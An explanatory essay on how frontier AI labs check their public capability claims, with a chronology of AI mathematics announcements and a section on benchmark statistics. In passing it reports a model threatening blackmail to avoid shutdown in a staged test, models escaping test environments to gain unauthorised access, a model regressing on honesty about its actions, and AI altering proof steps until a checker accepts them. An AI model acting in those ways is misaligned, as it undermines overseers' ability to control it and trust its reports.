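# Internal vetting of public capability claims at frontier AI labs

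## Capability claims and the people who make them

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their employees regularly tell the public what these models can do, and other people base decisions on those statements. What should an employee have to show, and to whom, before making one?

A capability claim is a public statement about what an AI model can do, cannot do or will soon do. Vetting is any check of that statement before release. How much vetting makes sense depends first on the kind of claim, because evidence that settles one kind can be useless for another.

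### Five kinds of claim

- A test score: in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company reported that Mythos 5.1 beat its earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost every cybersecurity test.
- A demonstration: in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company announced that the models had designed three working electronic devices from scratch.
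- A research result: Anthropic announced in the same post that the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.
- A forecast: an executive might predict in an interview that next year's model will run whole research projects alone.
- A statement that a model is below a danger threshold: Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon.

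To assess a score, a reader needs to know the questions, the settings and the number of tries. To assess a demonstration, they need to know how much a person helped and how often the model failed. A research result is often easier to assess, since a specialist can check a proof without access to the model that found it, though they can't check whether the model found it unaided. A forecaster has no results to show yet, only a trend and some assumptions.

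Threshold statements are the hardest to check. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Saying that a model is below it implies that testers did not find the ability and that they looked hard enough. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 stays below the weapons threshold, but asked what higher number would have put it above. The test results he quotes are mixed. Of 16 people who worked on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless the lab names a deciding number in advance, an outsider cannot tell which result should count for more.

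One statement about a capability threshold has had unusually close outside scrutiny. Anthropic published a redacted *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company told readers that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models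 Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, but it would have misled a reader who took it to mean that the mark was still some way off.

### Where the claims appear

Labs publish capability claims through channels that differ mainly in how much time they leave to check a statement before the public sees it. Investor filings are among the slowest, because the company is responsible for them under securities law and has its lawyers read them. Papers also leave time for checking, as do system cards, which labs publish with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. Since the lab chooses the release date, a colleague can compare each sentence with the data before publication.

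A launch post also leaves time for vetting, but its writers have to be brief. Anthropic's November post covered the devices, the black holes and a 30-hour formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem (a version of the proof that a computer can check) in a single sentence. A reader would need a page or more on each to judge it.

In press calls and interviews, colleagues can check prepared remarks beforehand but not answers to unexpected questions. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release the company had cancelled. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the *Journal* reported that the model had become worse at being honest about its own actions and at asking permission. Reporters could not try the model to check this. Podcasts are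 similar to interviews, except that the speaker usually has some days after recording to ask for a correction.

Posts on a personal account get no review time unless the author sets some aside. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that an OpenAI vice president's false October 2025 post about Erdős problems disappeared within days. By then, readers had already seen it. Such posts can be part of a lab's official communications. Amanda Carl Pratt, who oversees corporate communications at Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* that the lab releases much of its product news through social media and individual leaders. She also described podcasts as an increasingly popular place to put executives. A lab that checks its system card line by line but not its employees' personal accounts is probably leaving the more widely read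 text unchecked.

### Overclaiming and underclaiming

Overclaiming means stating or implying more capability than the evidence supports. Underclaiming means stating or implying less, including by leaving out what one knows. Both definitions compare a statement with its evidence, so a claim that turns out to be true may still have been an overclaim when it was made. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew a similar distinction about Anthropic's February 2026 report. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, which is different from finding that the risk was high.

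One finding can give rise to claims of very different size. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sets this out with a small formula:

$$C = \operatorname{Claim}(h, s, b, m)$$

Here *h* is the hypothesis, *s* the strength of the claim, *b* the boundary within which it should hold, and *m* its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". Suppose a model suggests a mechanism behind some disease. The model's output is enough to support the claim that it proposed a testable candidate. Claiming that the candidate found support in particular cell lines requires laboratory work. Claiming a general principle of the disease would require far more evidence, and claiming a "clinically validated therapy" would require trials in patients. A writer overclaims by raising *s* or *m*, or widening *b*, without new evidence.

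People often claim more about AI models than the evidence supports. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GPQA, a test of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which PhD experts score about 65 percent. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer questions of that type in those fields. A claim about specialised science in general would need evidence from more fields and from open-ended questions. The score gives little support to the broadest claim, that the model has graduate-level reasoning.

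Even calling a model "best" can overstate the evidence. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public benchmarks and checked whether the leading model had a meaningful lead, was consistent across tasks, and kept its rank when a dataset was removed, all of which readers would assume. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, at least one of these conditions failed. Some claims also lack a clear baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, gives the example of labs that describe a model as "above human average" without clearly defining which humans they mean.

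Underclaiming was named as a problem more recently. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, chose the word "for lack of a better term" to describe academics who, after years of hype, had begun to cite the failures of old systems as if current ones shared them. In a sample of ten conference papers analysing language models, none covered a model newer than summer 2019, and the median lag between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT, a model from 2018, did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 percent.

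Researchers still often generalise from particular models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts make claims about a whole class of AI.

The academics Bowman describes were mostly disparaging other people's systems, whereas a lab that underclaims is describing its own and has different reasons. Disclosing a worrying result can draw criticism. Fortune (2025) reported a backlash on social media after Anthropic disclosed that its Opus model, in a staged test, had often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid shutdown. Some critics said the result made them distrust the company as well as the model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic has since warned prospective shareholders that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash". A lab that admits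 to crossing a threshold also has to pay for the stronger safeguards.

People with nothing to sell also overclaim. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) finds overclaiming among both AI enthusiasts and people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, since both groups' arguments rely on AI being very powerful. Labs should therefore question a safety researcher's alarming post in the same way as a product manager's optimistic one.

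### What a reviewer may be checking for

A colleague who is asked to approve an employee's draft post may check whether it is true, whether it gives away confidential information, whether it would help someone do harm, whether it exposes the company to legal action, or whether it suits the company's message. These five checks require different people.

In an accuracy review, the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the statement. Salaudeen and colleagues offer a usable procedure: establish what the speaker claims and what the testers actually tested, then see whether the two match. This requires someone who has seen the data. Message control is vetting for whether the statement suits the organisation's interests, which a reviewer can judge without seeing any results. The two kinds of vetting can lead to the same conclusion. Pratt, whose team of 15 handles much of Google DeepMind's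 external communication, told Axios that overselling the technology does nobody any good. But a communications team is better placed to judge the tone of a claim than to audit the experiment behind it.

Confidentiality and hazard reviews remove details from capability claims, sometimes for good reason. The STREAM standard lets developers withhold details that would be dangerous to publish and have a third party attest to them instead, which keeps some check on accuracy. Deleting details without attestation removes that check, and can make a balanced statement misleading if the deleted part contained the caveats.

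A draft can pass four of the five checks and still be false. For example, a lab might write "our new model reasons like a graduate scientist" on the basis of a GPQA score. The sentence contains no trade secret and no instructions for making a weapon. A lawyer may think it too vague to sue over, and the communications office will probably like it. All four reviewers could approve it without asking whether answers to multiple-choice questions are evidence of reasoning.

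### Why outsiders cannot easily correct a lab

In most sciences, other researchers can catch a false claim by trying to repeat the work, but outsiders who want to check a claim about a frontier model may not have access to it. METR had unusual access to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. However, Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received a chance to try those models itself.

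Releasing a model helps outsiders check claims about its capabilities less than one might expect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testing in which Fable 5 passed 22.0 percent of tasks, behind 24.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and argues that Anthropic's safeguards made it impossible to measure the model's ability directly. Tests with the safeguards on measure a product that Anthropic can adjust at any time, while tests with them off would measure a model that the public cannot use.

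A model's score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing power that testers use to draw out its best performance. If a lab keeps its methods private and an outsider gets a lower score, the outsider cannot tell whether the lab exaggerated or the second test was poorly run. Academics are hardly better at disclosing their methods. *Frontier Lag* finds that only 21.2 percent of papers on models with a reasoning mode state which mode the researchers used, and 18.4 percent of the papers it read in full give the date of testing.

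Failed attempts are the easiest thing to leave out. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem once in a hundred tries. If staff run 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

If a model succeeds at a task once and fails on its other attempts, an announcement of the success would be accurate, but a reader who did not know about the failures would badly misjudge the model. The same success would be much stronger evidence of ability if it came from a single attempt.

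Even an evaluator with internal access may be unable to share what it saw. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The correction also came late. METR published its doubts about the mid-July models on November 5, nearly four months later, after Anthropic had issued system cards for newer models.

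### Who acts on the claims

The public uses capability claims to decide whether to trust a product and how worried to be. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. PBS reported that the announcements raised fears of models going rogue. Few of the people who worried could have examined the incidents themselves.

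Legislators decide which systems to regulate and how strictly. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that benchmark performance already plays a part in classifying a model's risk under Article 51 of the EU AI Act. An inflated score could lead to needless restrictions on a safe system, and a poorly chosen test could fail to identify a dangerous one.

Investors decide what a company is worth, and since Anthropic's stock market debut, which Palazzolo covered in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, they have included anyone with a brokerage account. Rival labs read the same announcements for hints about which methods work and how fast they need to move. Anthropic gave this as the reason for its redactions. Competitors may most want to read the same details that an accuracy reviewer would most like to see published.

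Safety researchers decide which problems to work on and estimate how long they have. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, many readers moved towards shorter timelines because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and a researcher with several years of work to plan would do so quite differently at each end of that range.

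## How checks on AI mathematics announcements changed, 2025 to 2026

Specialists can check a proof without access to the model, so they often expose mistakes in mathematics announcements within days. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made many such announcements between July 2025 and December 2026. Their checks before release got much better over that period, though not steadily. By the end, most complaints were about claims accompanying the mathematics, such as the claim that a problem had seen no progress for a decade.

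### July 2025: two gold medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. On July 19, 2025, Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six. The score was 35 points out of 42, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI had recruited three former Olympiad medallists to grade the proofs, which it also published. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, whose answers had been marked by the contest's own coordinators.

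OpenAI's score of 35 was the lowest that earned gold that year. Thang Luong of DeepMind pointed out that OpenAI's graders had not used the official marking guideline, and that losing one point would have turned the gold into a silver. The graders may well have been right, but OpenAI had chosen them itself.

There was also a dispute about timing. People in touch with the organisers said the organisers had asked AI labs to wait a week after the closing ceremony, so that the students would get attention first. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over, which it did. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said his company had waited until it had official grades and permission to share them. These accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI hadn't signed up for official grading and the organisers could have made a different request to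 the labs that had. Waiting a week would also have given OpenAI time to look for an official grader.

### October 2025: ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 was superhuman at searching the literature. His example was a problem that Bloom's site listed as open. GPT-5 had found a solution in a paper from some twenty years earlier. The post was accurate, except perhaps for the word "superhuman", and described a capability mathematicians would find useful.

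Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, then reported that he and a colleague had used GPT-5 in a bigger search and found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". This was still true, but a reader who had missed Bubeck's post could easily take "found solutions" to mean that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself.

According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, credited GPT-5 with solving ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and making partial progress on another 11. Sellke's ambiguous phrase, "listed as open", had described the problems' status on a website. Weil wrongly turned it into a claim that no mathematician had solved them, although nobody had learned anything new about the ten problems in between.

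Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he doesn't personally know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found ten papers he didn't know of. Weil deleted the post. Bubeck, who had spread similar claims, apologised and said he hadn't meant to mislead anyone.

Weil could have prevented this error without a number theory referee by showing his draft to Sellke, who knew where the ten solutions had come from and could have fixed the sentence in a minute.

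People have kept mistaking old results for new ones, though in less embarrassing forms. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), 14 of the 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked turned out to be in earlier papers. A model can produce a correct proof without anyone noticing that it is old, so a lab has to search the literature separately before calling a problem "unsolved".

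### February and May 2026: outside experts

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that leading mathematicians put together in early 2026 to test AI systems. The mathematicians had already solved the problems, so the models' answers could be compared with theirs. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its attempts on February 14. It initially thought the model's answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, and published an account conceding the error on February 20. By then it thought at least five of the ten answers had a high chance of being correct, and several others were still under review.

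OpenAI had described the answer as likely correct, so it could withdraw the claim without much damage. In its February account, OpenAI was also unusually frank about how much people had helped. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented, and passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification and style. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that this process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation.

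In May, OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture before announcing it. An unreleased model had produced the disproof. The conjecture, which was about 80 years old, said that among *n* points on a flat sheet, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only very slightly faster than *n*. Outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper, and OpenAI also published mathematicians' reactions. Tim Gowers, who holds the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

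OpenAI had chosen these readers, as it had chosen its Olympiad graders, but this time they wrote their own account of the argument in a paper that other people could check. Researchers soon built on the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five follow-up papers, one of which disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

It would be hard to repeat this for every result, because expert readers are scarce.

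### August 2026: ten results with Lean certificates

On August 1, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. They ranged from packing spheres in many dimensions to a problem related to cryptography. Quartz (2026) reported that the results came with a 249-page manuscript and a Lean certificate for each one, which is a proof written in the Lean language and checked step by step by computer. None of the ten certificates contained the word "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved yet.

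To make a certificate, someone states the theorem in Lean, using definitions also written in Lean, and then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. The kernel has had at least one serious bug, so careful people also run the proof through independently written checkers.

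Lean's kernel checks a proof against its formal statement, but somebody still has to compare that statement with what the lab is announcing. If a definition in the Lean file accidentally describes an object that can't exist, any theorem about such objects is trivially true, and Lean will accept it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses this kind of gap in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He thinks Lean code is an important signal, but that people need to run some tests on AI-written code before they rely on it.

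Lean also can't check whether an idea is new or whose it was, and OpenAI was criticized on these points. Its press statement had said the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about two of the ten. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented that argument as its own.

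The other complaint was about sofic groups. In algebra, a group is a set with a rule for combining its members, and a sofic group is one that simpler, finite groups can approximate in a particular way. OpenAI's model proved that at least one group is not sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Because the field had produced those papers, it had not been stuck for a decade.

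Miller called OpenAI's conduct deliberate and said it pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier work, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for the press statement. His explanation seems more likely to me in the soficity case, where the paper was more careful than the announcement. It doesn't explain Miller's complaint that the paper itself left out credit. OpenAI told the magazine that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and planned small updates to the paper.

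OpenAI also changed the sentence about the lost decade. OpenAI now describes each result as resolving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem, and the page has no note of the change. The original wording survives because other people quoted it, including Willison (2026) in a blog post that uses OpenAI's title, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

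Willison also noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. The cost of the successes was unclear too. Scientific American reported that the computing cost $2,000 in total, while Willison understood it to be just under $2,000 per problem. OpenAI's current wording reads more like a total. The ten theorems are proved whichever figure is right, but readers would draw rather different conclusions from the two figures about how capable the model is.

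### September 2026: Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to anyone who can show either that solutions to the equations always stay smooth or that they can break down. On September 8, OpenAI told reporters on a press call that an internal model had proved that solutions can break down. Nobody outside the company had seen the proof. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. OpenAI then published a write-up, a paper and a Lean proof (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*).

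A month after releasing ten results with certificates attached, OpenAI went back to announcing a result before publishing the proof. For the first few days, reporters had no way to check the company's claim. The Lean proof was complete soon after the announcement. About 10,000 copies of the model had worked on the problem for 88 hours, from September 1 to 5, and the formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. OpenAI could have delayed the call until everything was ready to publish.

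OpenAI's theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth external force acting on it. The official prize problem offers four statements to prove, and the two about breakdown, C and D, both allow such a force. OpenAI named those two, so its claim was accurate, though most people would need to look up the official wording to see that. The Next Web wondered whether a breakdown under such a force would satisfy the prize rules and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt, which I don't think is a good reading.

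Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof. They object to using the Lean proof as evidence that the written argument is correct. Their objection doesn't mean that the theorem is unproved, and Hales lists the forced Navier–Stokes breakdown among formalised theorems.

When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it is usually judged successful if Lean accepts the output. But if the written proof has a faulty step, the AI may change the meaning of that step until the code passes. If the theorem itself was translated faithfully, the valid Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the paper that mathematicians read still contains the mistake. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose in general. They show that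 this is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. A lab can use a Lean proof to support a claim that a theorem is true, but it needs a human reader before it can claim that its paper is correct.

There was also a dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. Buckmaster asked publicly whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had contributed. OpenAI denied using the two men's specific data. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approaches appeared to be different, but admitted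 that OpenAI had started the project after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem.

On the published page, OpenAI credits Buckmaster and Alpöge for concurrent work on a related set of fluid equations and offers to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. Outsiders can compare the two proofs but can't inspect the model's training data, so the main evidence about that data is OpenAI's own statement, which includes a caveat.

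### October 2026: 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI applied lessons from the summer when it released 722 papers on 372 problems at once. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes procedures for revising papers and correcting citations, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and figures on how many problems the company had tried. OpenAI had also consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI avoided superlatives in its announcement, describing "a broad range of new mathematical results," though other people used plenty.

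It had not finished checking, however. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42 percent. The notes that came with the papers warned that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke the argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. Buzzard notes that none of the three had a Lean version. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so a Lean version would probably have caught the error before release. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers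 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public history file it keeps alongside the papers, so anyone who had cited one of the three could find out what had gone wrong. This is a clear improvement on August, when readers had to find an old blog post to see what OpenAI had originally written. A similar log could work for other kinds of capability claim.

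A Lean badge next to a paper could still mislead. Buzzard looked at 290 of the theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases, or roughly one in eight, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes his example of paper 194, which proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, with no restriction on dimension. The main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and his impression is that it went public while some of the formalisations were incomplete. OpenAI therefore made no false statement on this point, but I doubt that many readers opened the files to see which theorems they covered.

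The same question came up in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture rules out "exotic" spheres, which have the overall shape of an ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many, but the proof Lean accepted does not cover that claim.

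The most useful new disclosure in October may have been the number of problems attempted. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and included 372 of them, about 9 percent, in the release. OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6 percent of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues call the overall rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is far below the 45 percent rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Readers could not have made this comparison without the number of attempts. Medicine has long had the same problem, with companies publishing the drug trials that went well and leaving out others.

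According to Novaknown, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that OpenAI's mathematics releases had reduced trust in the company and that it still had a lot of work to do to regain that trust.

### November and December 2026: Anthropic's proofs

Six weeks later Sutherland was checking a proof from Anthropic of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge had written the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model, and posted it in November, the day after the company's stock-market debut. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and nobody can yet explain why it works.

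It was nevertheless easy to tell what the proof established. Lean's shared mathematics library already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians had reviewed before the proof existed, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit his argument, even by accident. Every independent checking program accepted the proof, and Sutherland, who ran most of the checks, told NPR that he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had encountered.

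Anthropic had been much more cautious in August, when it announced that Claude had made progress on the problem but said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. It may have been right about those techniques, but many readers probably concluded that a proof was a long way off. Alpöge and Claude finished one about three months later.

On December 2, Anthropic released a much shorter paper, which settles the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, that has lengths and angles, and an operator is a rule that moves its points. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace that contains only zero. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers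 read and confirmed the argument before release and published a Lean proof with it. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"), told Russian readers that the machine check had succeeded and that it was now up to the scientific community.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows how to compare a formal statement with an announcement. The auditors first checked which kind of space the Lean statement was about. Mathematicians had found similar counterexamples in the 1980s, but in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined. If Claude's statement had allowed any Banach space, Lean would have accepted a proof of a result known for decades. The auditors expanded every definition and confirmed that the statement was about a Hilbert space.

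The auditors also tested the proof by removing the requirement that the subspace be closed. This made the statement false, and Lean rejected the proof. Three independent checkers accepted the original proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms and left no step out. The auditors found two preprints from 2023 that claimed the opposite of Anthropic's theorem. Another mathematician, Cătălin Badea, has published a step-by-step explanation of the construction for human readers. When the auditors looked again on December 6, Anthropic had issued no corrections.

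*Go Check Yourself* did not examine how many other open problems Anthropic had given to the model. That number is needed to estimate how often Claude can produce results like this one, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is correct.

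## Test scores that overstate or understate a model

The number of attempts behind a success matters as much for ordinary test scores as for mathematics, and other test conditions can also change a score a lot. Several groups tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the company's own results. The security company Irregular describes its hacking tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave the model 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave it work that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

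| Score | What the testers counted | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | Very hard maths problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | OpenAI |
| 98% | Physics calculations, with web search | Chandra and colleagues |
| 92% | The same calculations, without web search | Chandra and colleagues |
| 91% | Short hacking challenges solved at least once (20 of 22) | Irregular |
| 65% | Checklist items met in office research work | Hong and colleagues |
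| 59% | Average success in longer attack scenarios | Irregular |
| 39% | "Hard" attacks on real software and hardware | Irregular |
| 0% | "Elite" attacks on real software and hardware | Irregular |
| 0% | Office research tasks done well enough to accept unchanged | Hong and colleagues |

An OpenAI employee could truthfully post any of these. Much of the spread comes from the difficulty of the tasks, but some of it comes from how the testers ran the test and what they chose to count. A colleague reviewing such a post should ask:

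- Which version of the model got this score, and can the public use that version?
- How many attempts did it have, and is the figure an average or a best result?
- What tools, time and money did it have?
- What is the score being compared with, and did the other side work under the same conditions?
- Which results did the testers leave out?

### How many attempts

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of completing a task each time it tries, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

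$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in eight tries is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. A lab can therefore report either 20 percent or 83 percent for the same model on such tasks. Either figure can be useful. Someone looking for a new proof, or a way into a computer network, needs to succeed only once. Irregular's 20 out of 22 is an "at least once" figure, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 59 percent average.

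Someone who wants to hand a model a job without checking its work needs to know the chance that it succeeds on every try. This is *pᵏ* for *k* independent tries, each with a *p* chance of success. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has only a 43 percent chance of being right eight times in a row.

Using the first formula to convert a single-try average into an "at least once" score usually gives too high a number. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) includes results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 100 questions from a test called PHYBench. Under the original marking, the model averaged 26.5 percent over four tries. If it had had a 26.5 percent chance on every question, it would have got about 71 percent of them right at least once in four tries. The actual figure was 34 percent. The marking program passed and failed mostly the same questions each time,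 so extra tries added little. When questions vary in difficulty, the formula gives only an upper limit, so a reviewer has to ask for both the single-try average and the measured "at least once" score.

### Luck, and picking the winner

A score is also an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the test has *n* separate questions, the standard error of the score is

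$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80 percent on 50 tasks has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 69 to 91 percent. A four-point lead over a rival on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a new model is better.

Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once on their 50 problems and warn readers about the uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without it, a gap they consider well within the margin of error. GLM 5.3, one of the weaker models they tested, solved 21 with search and 26 without it. It did worse with search mainly because it made a sign error early in a group of linked problems, which made its later answers wrong too. The formula for the margin of error assumes that questions are independent, so it understates the uncertainty on a test with linked questions.

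Luck distorts a reported score more when somebody picks the best of several. Suppose a developer trains 27 variants of a model, all with a true success rate of 80 percent, and gives each a different 50-question test. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant would score around 90 percent. Publishing that score would overstate the variant's true success rate by about ten points. On a second test, its score would probably drop back towards 80.

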